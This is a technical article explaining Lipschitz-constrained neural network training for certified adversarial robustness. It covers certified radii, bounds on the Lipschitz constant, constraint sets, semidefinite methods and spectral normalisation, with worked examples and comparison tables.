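# Lipschitz-constrained training for adversarial robustness: exact projection, approximate projection and spectral normalisation

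## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees about adversarial inputs

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Lipschitz-constrained training fits such a classifier, usually a neural network, so that a small change to the pixels can change the scores only by a small, known amount. This guarantees that no change to the pixels within a stated distance of a given image alters the prediction. The guarantee holds only while the network's weights stay within certain limits. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce these limits, which differ in how much they reduce accuracy and lengthen training.

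In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every image and every network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in image recognition, classified a whole set of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but still left about half of the predictions correct, while deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 left none correct.

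*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the way a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the sum. The total increase is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum rises by 7. In the paper, a shift of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

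### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on this kind of amplification. For a function F it is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If L is 3, the output moves at most three times as far as the input.

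The Lipschitz constant of the map from x to Wx, where W is a matrix, is the most by which W can stretch any vector. This is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, and it equals the largest singular value of W. In the plane, the vectors of length 1 form a circle, which W maps to an ellipse (possibly a flattened one). The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 2. The same holds in any number of dimensions, with an ellipsoid in place of the ellipse. Adding a bias b, as the layers of a network do, does not change the Lipschitz constant, because b cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

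A bound on L turns into a certificate in a few lines. Suppose the network gives its highest score to class y, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input. The list of scores then moves by some vector v whose length is at most L‖δ‖. To overturn the prediction in favour of another class j, the attacker has to close the gap between the scores of y and j. The most efficient way to spend a movement of fixed length is to lower the score of y by some amount a, raise the score of j by the same a, and leave the rest alone. That movement has length √(a² + a²) = √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, which is √2 times its length. So the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the gap:

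certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) give the full proof in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Only the class with the second-highest score needs checking, because the remaining classes score lower. The scores are taken before any final softmax, which turns them into probabilities.

For a prediction with a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354 if the network has L = 1 and 0.118 if it has L = 3. A common test radius for small colour images is 36/255 = 0.141, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The bound therefore certifies the prediction at the test radius for the first network but not for the second, which would need a gap of 0.6. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, an attacker limited to the test radius can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds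 of a step each.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the gap to L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so designers can fix L at 1 and concentrate on widening the gap, which several training losses are designed to do. For the same reason, a wide gap is not evidence of robustness on its own. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers on the same photograph. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network, had a gap of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which is possible only if its L is at least about 100. A network with L held at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

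The formula stays valid with any upper bound on L in place of L, although an overestimate gives a smaller certified radius than L itself would. An underestimate makes the certificate invalid.

### Bounding the constant of a whole network

A network is a chain of simple functions, and constants multiply along a chain. If the first layer moves its output at most L₁ times as far as its input, and the second moves its own output at most L₂ times as far as that, the two together move at most L₁·L₂ times as far. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. A network of linear layers W₁, …, W_K with ReLUs between them therefore satisfies

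L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues derived this product bound in the same paper that named adversarial examples. It also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is a linear map, though its matrix is very large. Max-pooling has constant 1, and where a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) corrected the constant for the sigmoid from 1, the value used in earlier work, to ¼. The old value gave a valid bound, but a looser one than necessary. The product bound does not cover the standard attention layers of transformers, because they have no finite constant.

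The same product works for other measures of distance if every factor uses the matrix norm that matches the distance. For example, if distance means the largest change to any single input coordinate, the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out.

For networks trained in the usual way, the product of the layer bounds is very large. Szegedy and colleagues listed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, which multiply to about 793,000. With that L, a gap of 10 certifies a radius of 0.000009. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

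Much of that size is overestimation, because the product assumes that every layer receives its input along the direction it stretches most, which rarely happens. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the product bound is 4. Together, though, they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed how such mismatches accumulate. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant singular value per layer, each activation layer reduces the attainable stretch by a factor of about π, which the product bound does not account for. They also trained small ReLU networks on inputs with two coordinates, where a fine grid of test points gives a close estimate of the true constant.

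| Layers | Product bound | Grid-search estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The networks barely grew more sensitive with depth, while the bound grew enormously. Tighter bounds exist but take more computation, and Scaman and Virmaux's own reduced the last figure to 2,463. The bound can also be loose because L describes the network's greatest sensitivity anywhere in the input space, and the network may be much less sensitive near a given image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this point in favour of local bounds.

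But how loose the bound is depends heavily on how the network was trained, which makes the approach workable. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound exceeded the true constant by a factor of about 40 for an ordinary small image classifier. They then trained the same architecture with the bound included in the loss, so that lowering the bound reduced the loss, and the factor fell to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median distance at which attacks on the ordinary network succeeded, 0.97.

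Computing L exactly would remove the slack in the bound, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and few people expect to find one. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. At any given input, each neuron is either on or off, and the network acts as the matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The exact constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the on/off patterns that can occur, and 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers. They encoded a known NP-hard problem, maximising a certain quadratic function over a cube, in the weights, so any fast method for computing L would also solve that problem.

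*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that the Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate, at least when distance means the sum of the changes or the largest single change. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate even within a factor close to the size of the network's description. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the hardness of exact computation to every p-norm, the family of distances that includes the Euclidean one. They also found that having few input coordinates helps less than one might hope, because under the same conjecture no method is essentially faster than brute force. The brute-force method lists every region on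 which the network is linear, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) reports that the Euclidean case remains hard even when the network is restricted to convex functions.

Constrained training avoids computing L. It keeps the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1, so L ≤ 1 by the product bound.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

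Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, these are the correct predictions with a gap of at least 0.2. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched for a harmful perturbation of length up to ε. Ideally we would know the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every such perturbation. This share lies between certified accuracy, which can be too low because the bound is loose, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high because the attack can miss harmful perturbations.

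The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be large. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers, with their Lipschitz bound in the loss. It classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly, and 86.9% after an attack of size 0.2. The certificates guaranteed a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the images. The attack result is an upper bound on robust accuracy at size 0.2, and the lower bound from the certificates is probably far below it. An otherwise similar network trained with ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, scored 98.3% on clean images and 72.4% under the same attack. Training with the Lipschitz bound therefore seemed to help against attacks by more than could be proved.

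Accuracy under attack is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks and then fails against a stronger or merely better-tuned one. A certificate remains valid against new attacks, provided the bound and the arithmetic behind it are right.

The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the network confidently mistakes a dog for a cat, it will make the same mistake throughout the certified neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a classifier ignores its input and always returns the same class. Its L is 0, so nothing can change its predictions, and with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius. A certified radius therefore means little unless the accuracy is reported with it. The certificate also does not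 cover changes that are large in Euclidean distance but harmless to a human viewer, such as shifting the picture sideways by a few pixels.

Lipschitz-constrained training has three main alternatives. Adversarial training feeds the network adversarial examples during training. It often works well, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But it guarantees nothing, because the attack used in training only approximates the worst case, and it can take a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues report that the strongest such model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Formal verification takes a trained network and tries to prove that no perturbation of a given size changes a given prediction. A complete verifier always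 reaches an answer, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers sometimes return no answer, and neither kind makes the network more robust. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the predictions. It works with any classifier and certifies a radius, but the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, and every prediction needs many passes through the network. A Lipschitz-constrained network gives a deterministic certificate from a single pass, but it is harder to train, because training has to maintain the constraint, and less accurate, because the constraint excludes many functions that would fit the data better.

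### Two ways to impose the constraint

Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step against it, W ← W − α∇ℓ(W), where ℓ is the loss and α the step size. This update does not limit the spectral norm, so a matrix that starts inside the constraint set will usually drift out of it.

One remedy is to restore the constraint after each update by replacing W with P(W), where P maps any matrix into the allowed set or close to it. P runs once per update, outside the gradient computation, and the network uses the stored weights directly. The drawback is that the gradient step does not account for the correction that follows, so the correction may undo part of the step's progress.

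The alternative is to build the constraint into the weights. The trainer stores a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed map whose output always satisfies the constraint. Gradient descent updates θ by differentiating through Φ, so each step accounts for how Φ will change the result. This adds computation to training, which must evaluate Φ on every forward pass and differentiate it on every backward pass. After training, the user can compute Φ(θ) once and store it, and a dense layer then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. Spectral normalisation normally takes this second form, with Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖, while exact projection fits naturally into the first, as the map P.

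A softer option is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move further outside the constraint set. The penalty pulls the weights towards the set but doesn't guarantee that they reach it, so you still have to measure the spectral norms after training before claiming any robustness radius.

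## Choosing which weights are allowed

Keeping every layer's spectral norm at or below 1 is the simplest way to guarantee L ≤ 1, but it isn't the only one. Neacșu (2019), in *Real-Time Gesture Recognition System*, set out three constraint sets for a network that recognises hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles. For weight matrices W₁, …, W_K and a limit ρ, they are:

| What the trainer limits | Formula | Convex | Guarantee |
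|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of each layer | ‖W_k‖ ≤ ρ for every k | Yes | L ≤ ρ^K |
| Product of the norms | ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ ≤ ρ | No | L ≤ ρ |
| Norm of the product | ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖ ≤ ρ | No | L ≤ ρ, but only under extra conditions |

All three guarantees assume activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. When ρ = 1, each set in the table contains the one above it, so each row allows more choices of weights than the previous one.

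A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given matrix, so each matrix has only one projection onto it. The matrices that satisfy a layer's norm limit form a convex set because the norm of an average of two matrices is never more than the average of their norms.

### Limiting the norms of the layers

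With a limit on each layer, the trainer can check and correct each matrix separately. But the limits multiply with depth. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) uses a single limit λ for all layers, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network of depth d by λ^d. Over ten layers, a limit of 1.1 gives a bound of 2.6 and a limit of 2 gives 1,024. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives each layer its own limit, so the network's bound is the product of these limits. After an update, it scales down any matrix that exceeds its limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) also limits individual matrices when training transformers.

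Limiting only the product of the norms lets one layer have norm 10 if another has norm 0.1. Neacșu describes this as a weaker constraint that gives the network more freedom to learn. However, the set of allowed weights is no longer convex. Take two layers of one neuron each, with ρ = 1. The weight pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both allowed, but their midpoint (5.05, 5.05) has a product of 25.5. There may also be more than one nearest allowed point. From (3, 3), the pairs (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62) are equally near, at a distance of 2.65. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), which trains a network to imitate a controller, avoids choosing between such points by scaling all matrices down by the same factor. From (3, 3), this gives (1, 1), which is allowed but slightly further away, at a distance of 2.83.

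The looser limit doesn't let a ReLU network represent any new functions. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with weight norms 10 and 0.1 can therefore be rescaled to have norms 1 and 1. The looser limit does change which weights gradient descent can pass through, so it may change where training ends up. This rescaling doesn't preserve the function with tanh or sigmoid activations, so for those networks the looser limit can allow new functions.

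### Limiting the norm of the product

The product of the norms ignores how the layers fit together, whereas the norm of the product takes it into account. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs, two outputs and these weights:

W₁ = diag(1, 0.1), W₂ = diag(0.1, 1), W₂W₁ = diag(0.1, 0.1).

Each layer has norm 1, so the product of the norms is 1, but the norm of the product is 0.1. The network passes each input through a ReLU and multiplies it by 0.1, so its true constant is 0.1. For a prediction with a gap of 0.5, a certificate based on the product of the norms would give a radius of 0.354, when 3.54 is justified. A limit of 1 on the norm of the product would still let the trainer raise W₂ to diag(1, 10), but the same limit on the product of the norms would not, because that product is already 1.

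So when does the norm of the product bound the true constant? Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, proved that it does if all weights are nonnegative and the activations satisfy two conditions. Each activation must act on every neuron separately, and it must be averaged. An activation R is α-averaged, for some α between 0 and 1, if

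R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x),

where Q is a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. ReLU is ½-averaged because it equals ½x + ½|x|. More generally, a function of one number is ½-averaged if it never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, which covers leaky ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Operators with α = ½ are also known as firmly nonexpansive. The absolute value needs α = 1, the weakest case, and the result for nonnegative weights still holds for it.

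For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the proof is short. Compare the network at two inputs, x and x′. At each neuron, the change in output equals the change in input times some number between 0 and 1. Collect these numbers in diagonal matrices Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on. For three layers, the change in the network's output is then

W₃Λ₂W₂Λ₁W₁(x − x′).

If no weight is negative, inserting the Λ matrices can only lower the entries of W₃W₂W₁, and never below zero, so it can't raise the product's spectral norm. The output therefore moves at most ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ times as far as the input.

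With ReLUs, the bound is usually exact. If every neuron has at least one positive incoming weight, large enough inputs switch all the neurons on, and the network then multiplies its input by W₃W₂W₁ and adds a constant. With tanh, the bound can stay above the true constant, because the slope reaches 1 only where a neuron's input is zero, and the biases may prevent all the neurons from having zero input at once.

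The activations must also act on each neuron separately for the result to hold. Combettes and Pesquet built a two-layer network with positive weights whose activation mixes the two hidden neurons by applying a reflection before and after tanh. The product of the weight matrices has norm 54.7, but they found a small perturbation that the network stretches by a factor of 58.2. Max-pooling and activations that sort their inputs also mix neurons, so the result doesn't cover them.

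### Why the signs matter

With negative weights, the norm of the product can miss the network's sensitivity entirely. Let W₁ be the column (1, −1) and W₂ the row (1, 1), with ReLUs between them. The network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

whose constant is 1. But W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so this network satisfies any limit on the norm of the product, however small. The weights could all be a thousand times larger and the norm would still be 0. The product of the norms is √2 · √2 = 2, which is valid but twice too large.

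The failure comes from cancellation. The weights multiply to +1 along one path from input to output and to −1 along the other, so they sum to 0 in the matrix product. But the two paths are never active at once, because one ReLU is on for positive x and the other for negative x. Combettes and Pesquet's condition is slightly broader than nonnegative weights, requiring only that no two paths to the same output have weight products of opposite sign.

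Neacșu states that for suitable activations the norm of the product is a lower bound on the network's constant. Combettes and Pesquet proved only that the norm lies below their own estimates of the constant. The norm can exceed the constant itself. For example, the function ReLU(−ReLU(x) − 1) is zero everywhere, so its constant is 0, but the product of its weights (1, −1 and an output weight of 1) has norm 1. So for signed weights, the norm of the product is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the constant.

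Combettes and Pesquet also gave a bound that stays valid with signed weights. For two layers and ReLUs it is the average of the two quantities discussed so far:

L ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖).

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) gives a simple derivation of the formula. A diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 can be written as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity and Z has norm at most 1. Substituting this for the ReLUs splits the network's matrix into ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂ZW₁, and bounding each part separately gives the formula. For the |x| network, the formula gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is exact. For the diagonal example it gives 0.55, better than 1 but far from 0.1.

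With more layers, the same substitution at every activation layer produces one term for each way of cutting the chain of matrices into blocks, so the number of terms doubles with each hidden layer. Combettes and Pesquet tested the three-layer version on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. The bound averaged 67% of the product of the norms. The largest norm over all on/off patterns of the ReLUs was tighter, at 45%, but checking every pattern is practical only for very small networks.

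Another idea is to replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the resulting matrices and take the norm of the product. Combettes and Pesquet showed that this also bounds the Lipschitz constant when activations act on each neuron separately. But in Euclidean distance, this bound can be worse than the product of the layers' norms. Pintore and Després give the example of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose spectral norm rises from 1.41 to 2 when the negative entry is made positive. They prove that the bound is never worse than the product of the norms when distance is measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one.

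### What nonnegative weights give up

Requiring nonnegative weights is a severe restriction. If the activation functions are also nondecreasing, raising an input can never lower any of the network's outputs. In an image classifier, for example, making a pixel brighter could never lower a class score. *EMG-Based Automatic Gesture Recognition Using Lipschitz-Regularized Neural Networks* uses nonnegative weights because accurate Lipschitz bounds are available for such networks. The experiments on small networks below show how much the restriction reduces accuracy and how a construction called ABBA is meant to recover the loss.

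The looser limit also offers less than the diagonal example suggests. After W₂ rises to diag(1, 10), the network computes the ReLU of each input, but two identity matrices compute the same function, and the product of their norms is only 1. Multiplying the second hidden neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 turns the first network into the second.

For ReLU networks with strictly positive weights, such a rescaling always exists. Take the unit vector v that the full product W_K⋯W₁ stretches most, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of its image. Pass v forwards through the weight matrices, ignoring biases and activations, and pass u backwards through their transposes. Each hidden neuron then has a forward value h and a backward value g, both positive. Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by √(g/h) and its outgoing weights by √(h/g). The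 function stays the same, and the product of the norms falls to exactly the norm of the original product. (The values √(gh) form a positive singular vector of each rescaled hidden layer, and by the Perron–Frobenius theorem a positive singular vector of a positive matrix belongs to its largest singular value.)

So for these networks, all three limits at ρ = 1 allow the same functions. If limiting the norm of the product gives better accuracy, the reason must be how training changes the weights or how closely the stated bound matches the true constant.

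### Fixing all layers but one

The set of weights with ‖W_K⋯W₁‖ ≤ ρ is not convex, but it becomes convex if only one layer may change. Let W be that layer, A the product of the later matrices and B the product of the earlier ones. The constraint is then

‖A W B‖ ≤ ρ.

AWB depends linearly on W, and the norm is convex, so the allowed W form a convex set. The set stays convex if entries must also be nonnegative, because the intersection of two convex sets is convex. In the diagonal example, with W₁ = diag(1, 0.1) held fixed and ρ = 1, a diagonal W₂ = diag(a, b) is allowed whenever |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 10. The bound on b is looser because W₁ scales the second coordinate by 0.1.

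The trainer can therefore update the layers one at a time, recomputing A and B before each update. If every update respects the limit, so does the whole network. Updating all layers at once with the old A and B would break the guarantee, because two layers could both grow, each within a limit computed from the other's old weights. The nearest nonnegative W that satisfies ‖AWB‖ ≤ ρ has no closed formula, so Neacșu computes it with an iterative projection algorithm. Fixing the other layers also makes the limit on the product of the norms convex, because the remaining layer's norm must then be at most ρ divided by the product of the other norms.

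### Semidefinite constraints for signed weights

Semidefinite constraints give a tighter bound than the product of the norms without forbidding negative weights. They rely on the fact that an activation can't respond arbitrarily. Between two inputs to the network, let Δv be the change at the input of one neuron and Δz the change at its output. If the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, Δz has the same sign as Δv and is no larger in size, so

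Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Now give each neuron i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0. If some choice of multipliers satisfies

‖Δoutput‖² + 2 Σᵢ tᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δinput‖²

for all possible values of Δinput and Δz, then L is a valid bound, because the sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce. Both sides are quadratic in the changes, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix be negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue. A standard solver can then search for the multipliers that give the smallest L. This is a semidefinite program.

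The |x| network shows how the condition uses the ReLUs. Its hidden changes are Δz₁ and Δz₂, and its output change is their sum. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left side simplifies to

Δx² − (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)²,

which is never more than Δx². So L = 1 is proved, and it is exact. For the diagonal example, multipliers of 0.01 and 1 give L = 0.1, also exact.

| Bound | \|x\| network | Diagonal example |
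|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 0.1 |
| Product of the norms | 2 | 1 |
| Norm of the product | 0 (invalid) | 0.1 |
| Combettes–Pesquet average | 1 | 0.55 |
| Semidefinite bound, best multipliers | 1 | 0.1 |

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, turned this way of estimating L into a training constraint. The matrix contains products of weights and multipliers, so the condition isn't convex in both together. They fix the multipliers and rearrange the condition to make it linear in the weights and L², so the allowed weights form a convex set. The bound is looser if the fixed multipliers are a poor match for the weights. With both multipliers set to 1, the diagonal example gets a bound of 0.71 instead of 0.1. Pauli and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network first and taking the multipliers from a semidefinite estimate of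 its Lipschitz constant.

One training method keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent adjusts one copy to fit the data, a semidefinite program adjusts the other to satisfy the constraint, and a third update pulls the copies together. The method can either minimise the Lipschitz bound L along with the loss or hold L at a chosen value. If L is held fixed, the bound holds throughout training, but only for the copy that the semidefinite program produces, so a user who wants the guarantee must deploy that copy.

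Pauli and colleagues reported results for the version that minimises L. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used one hidden layer of 50 neurons and shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels:

| Training | Accuracy | Bound on L | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Semidefinite | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

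The semidefinite method cut the Lipschitz bound by a factor of 11 and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while the simple penalty lost 6 points to reach a similar bound. Training with the semidefinite method took about 45 times as long. The comparison doesn't include a network with limits on the norms of its layers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a constraint needing less computation would have achieved. The evaluation used random noise rather than attacks and did not include certified accuracy.

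Pauli and colleagues also corrected an error in LipSDP, the original semidefinite estimator, which their method builds on. The most accurate of LipSDP's variants added terms that couple pairs of neurons. Pauli and colleagues constructed a two-neuron network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but for which this variant accepts arbitrarily small values of L. The variants without these terms remain valid. Older implementations may contain the faulty variant, so it is worth checking which one they use.

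The main obstacle is size, because the time to solve a semidefinite program grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns, and here the weights themselves are unknowns. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) replaced the separate program with a barrier, a term in the loss that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the allowed set. They also took advantage of the large matrix being mostly empty, since each layer interacts only with its neighbours. This let them train deep convolutional networks, including the critic of an image-generating Wasserstein GAN.

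*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) removes the need to fix the multipliers by changing variables so that the matrix condition is convex in the new weights and multipliers together. The link back to the original weights remains nonconvex, so training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and the computation still grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For larger networks, the paper splits the condition into one per layer and checks it on random low-dimensional subspaces, and it reports competitive accuracy on tests up to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the split loses much of the semidefinite approach's advantage. By the paper's own theorem, the best value for each separate layer is the square of its spectral norm, which leads back to the product of the norms. A check on random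 subspaces can also miss the direction that a layer stretches most, so a certificate would still need the full norms.

Another way to avoid the solver is to compute the weights with a formula whose output always satisfies the condition. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) does this for a weighted version of the layer limits. The norm of a single layer, and even the product of all the layers' norms, can exceed 1 while the network's Lipschitz constant stays at or below 1.

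### Matching the constraint to the network

For a deep network with signed weights, limits on the layer norms are the natural starting point. They require one spectral norm per layer, work with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, including those that mix neurons, and can be enforced on each layer separately. However, the product of the layer norms can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant, and the gap builds up when one layer shrinks the directions that the next one stretches. Orthogonal weights reduce this gap because a square orthogonal layer doesn't shrink any direction.

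Limiting the product of the norms makes most sense with tanh or sigmoid activations, where it allows more functions than limiting each norm separately. With ReLUs, the only possible benefit is easier training, and a disadvantage is that the set of allowed weights is no longer convex.

Limiting the norm of the product is a good choice when nonnegative weights suit the task and the network is small enough to update one layer at a time. The resulting bound is often exact. Without the sign condition, the norm of the product should never serve as a certificate, as the |x| network shows.

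Semidefinite constraints are worth their training time mainly for small networks with signed weights, such as controllers, where a factor of 2 or 10 in the bound decides whether the guarantee is useful. For larger networks, a user can train with layer limits, which take little compute, and then solve a semidefinite program once, with the weights fixed, to look for a smaller L and a larger certified radius.

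## Spectral normalisation step by step

Limiting the norm of every layer requires tracking those norms throughout training. A full singular value decomposition would give them exactly, but it takes too long to repeat for every layer at every update. Spectral normalisation needs only the largest singular value, which it estimates with two matrix–vector products per layer.

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) developed spectral normalisation for image generation rather than robustness. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient can be zero, leaving the generator nothing to learn from. Miyato and colleagues therefore restricted the discriminator to functions with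 a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

### The algorithm

For each layer, the program stores a free matrix θ and a vector u of length 1, which starts in a random direction. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute θᵀu and scale it to length 1. Call the result v.
2. Compute θv and scale it to length 1. This is the new u.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as s = uᵀθv.
4. Run the network with W = θ/s as the layer's weights.
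5. Differentiate the loss with respect to θ, including the division by s, and update θ.

The first two lines are one round of power iteration. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, then rescales u to length 1. The part with the largest singular value grows fastest, so u turns towards it. For θ = diag(3, 1, 0.5) and a u with three equal entries, the estimates after one, two and three rounds are 2.83, 2.998 and 2.99998. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together.

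One round per training step is usually enough, because an update changes θ only slightly and the u from the previous step is still nearly right. Miyato and colleagues found that the norms of the normalised layers mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05 during training. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so dividing by it can leave a layer slightly above the limit. A certificate therefore needs a more careful check after training. Some implementations store v as well as u to compute s at test time without another round.

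Dividing by the Frobenius norm would be simpler and would also keep the spectral norm at or below 1. But the 100-by-100 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10, so after this division it would shrink every input vector to a tenth of its length. Only a matrix with a single nonzero singular value would end up with a spectral norm of exactly 1. Miyato and colleagues saw a similar effect with two older methods, scaling each row of the matrix to length 1 and truncating large entries. In the first five layers of the discriminator, both methods concentrated the weights in a few directions, while spectral normalisation left the singular values more evenly spread.

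### Differentiating through the division

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W that the layer uses, and let ⟨G, W⟩ be the sum of the products of their matching entries. A small change dθ changes the largest singular value by uᵀ(dθ)v, so the quotient rule gives

∂ℓ/∂θ = (G − ⟨G, W⟩ uvᵀ) / ‖θ‖.

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second accounts for the divisor, the largest singular value of θ. Lowering this value makes W grow in every other direction, so the update lowers it if that growth would reduce the loss. Miyato and colleagues describe the second term as a penalty that adapts to the data and prevents a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

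Multiplying θ by a constant does not change W, so the gradient has no component along θ. A plain gradient step is therefore at right angles to θ and, by Pythagoras' theorem, makes θ slightly longer. As θ grows, the division by ‖θ‖ in the formula makes later steps smaller, so spectral normalisation also changes the effective step size.

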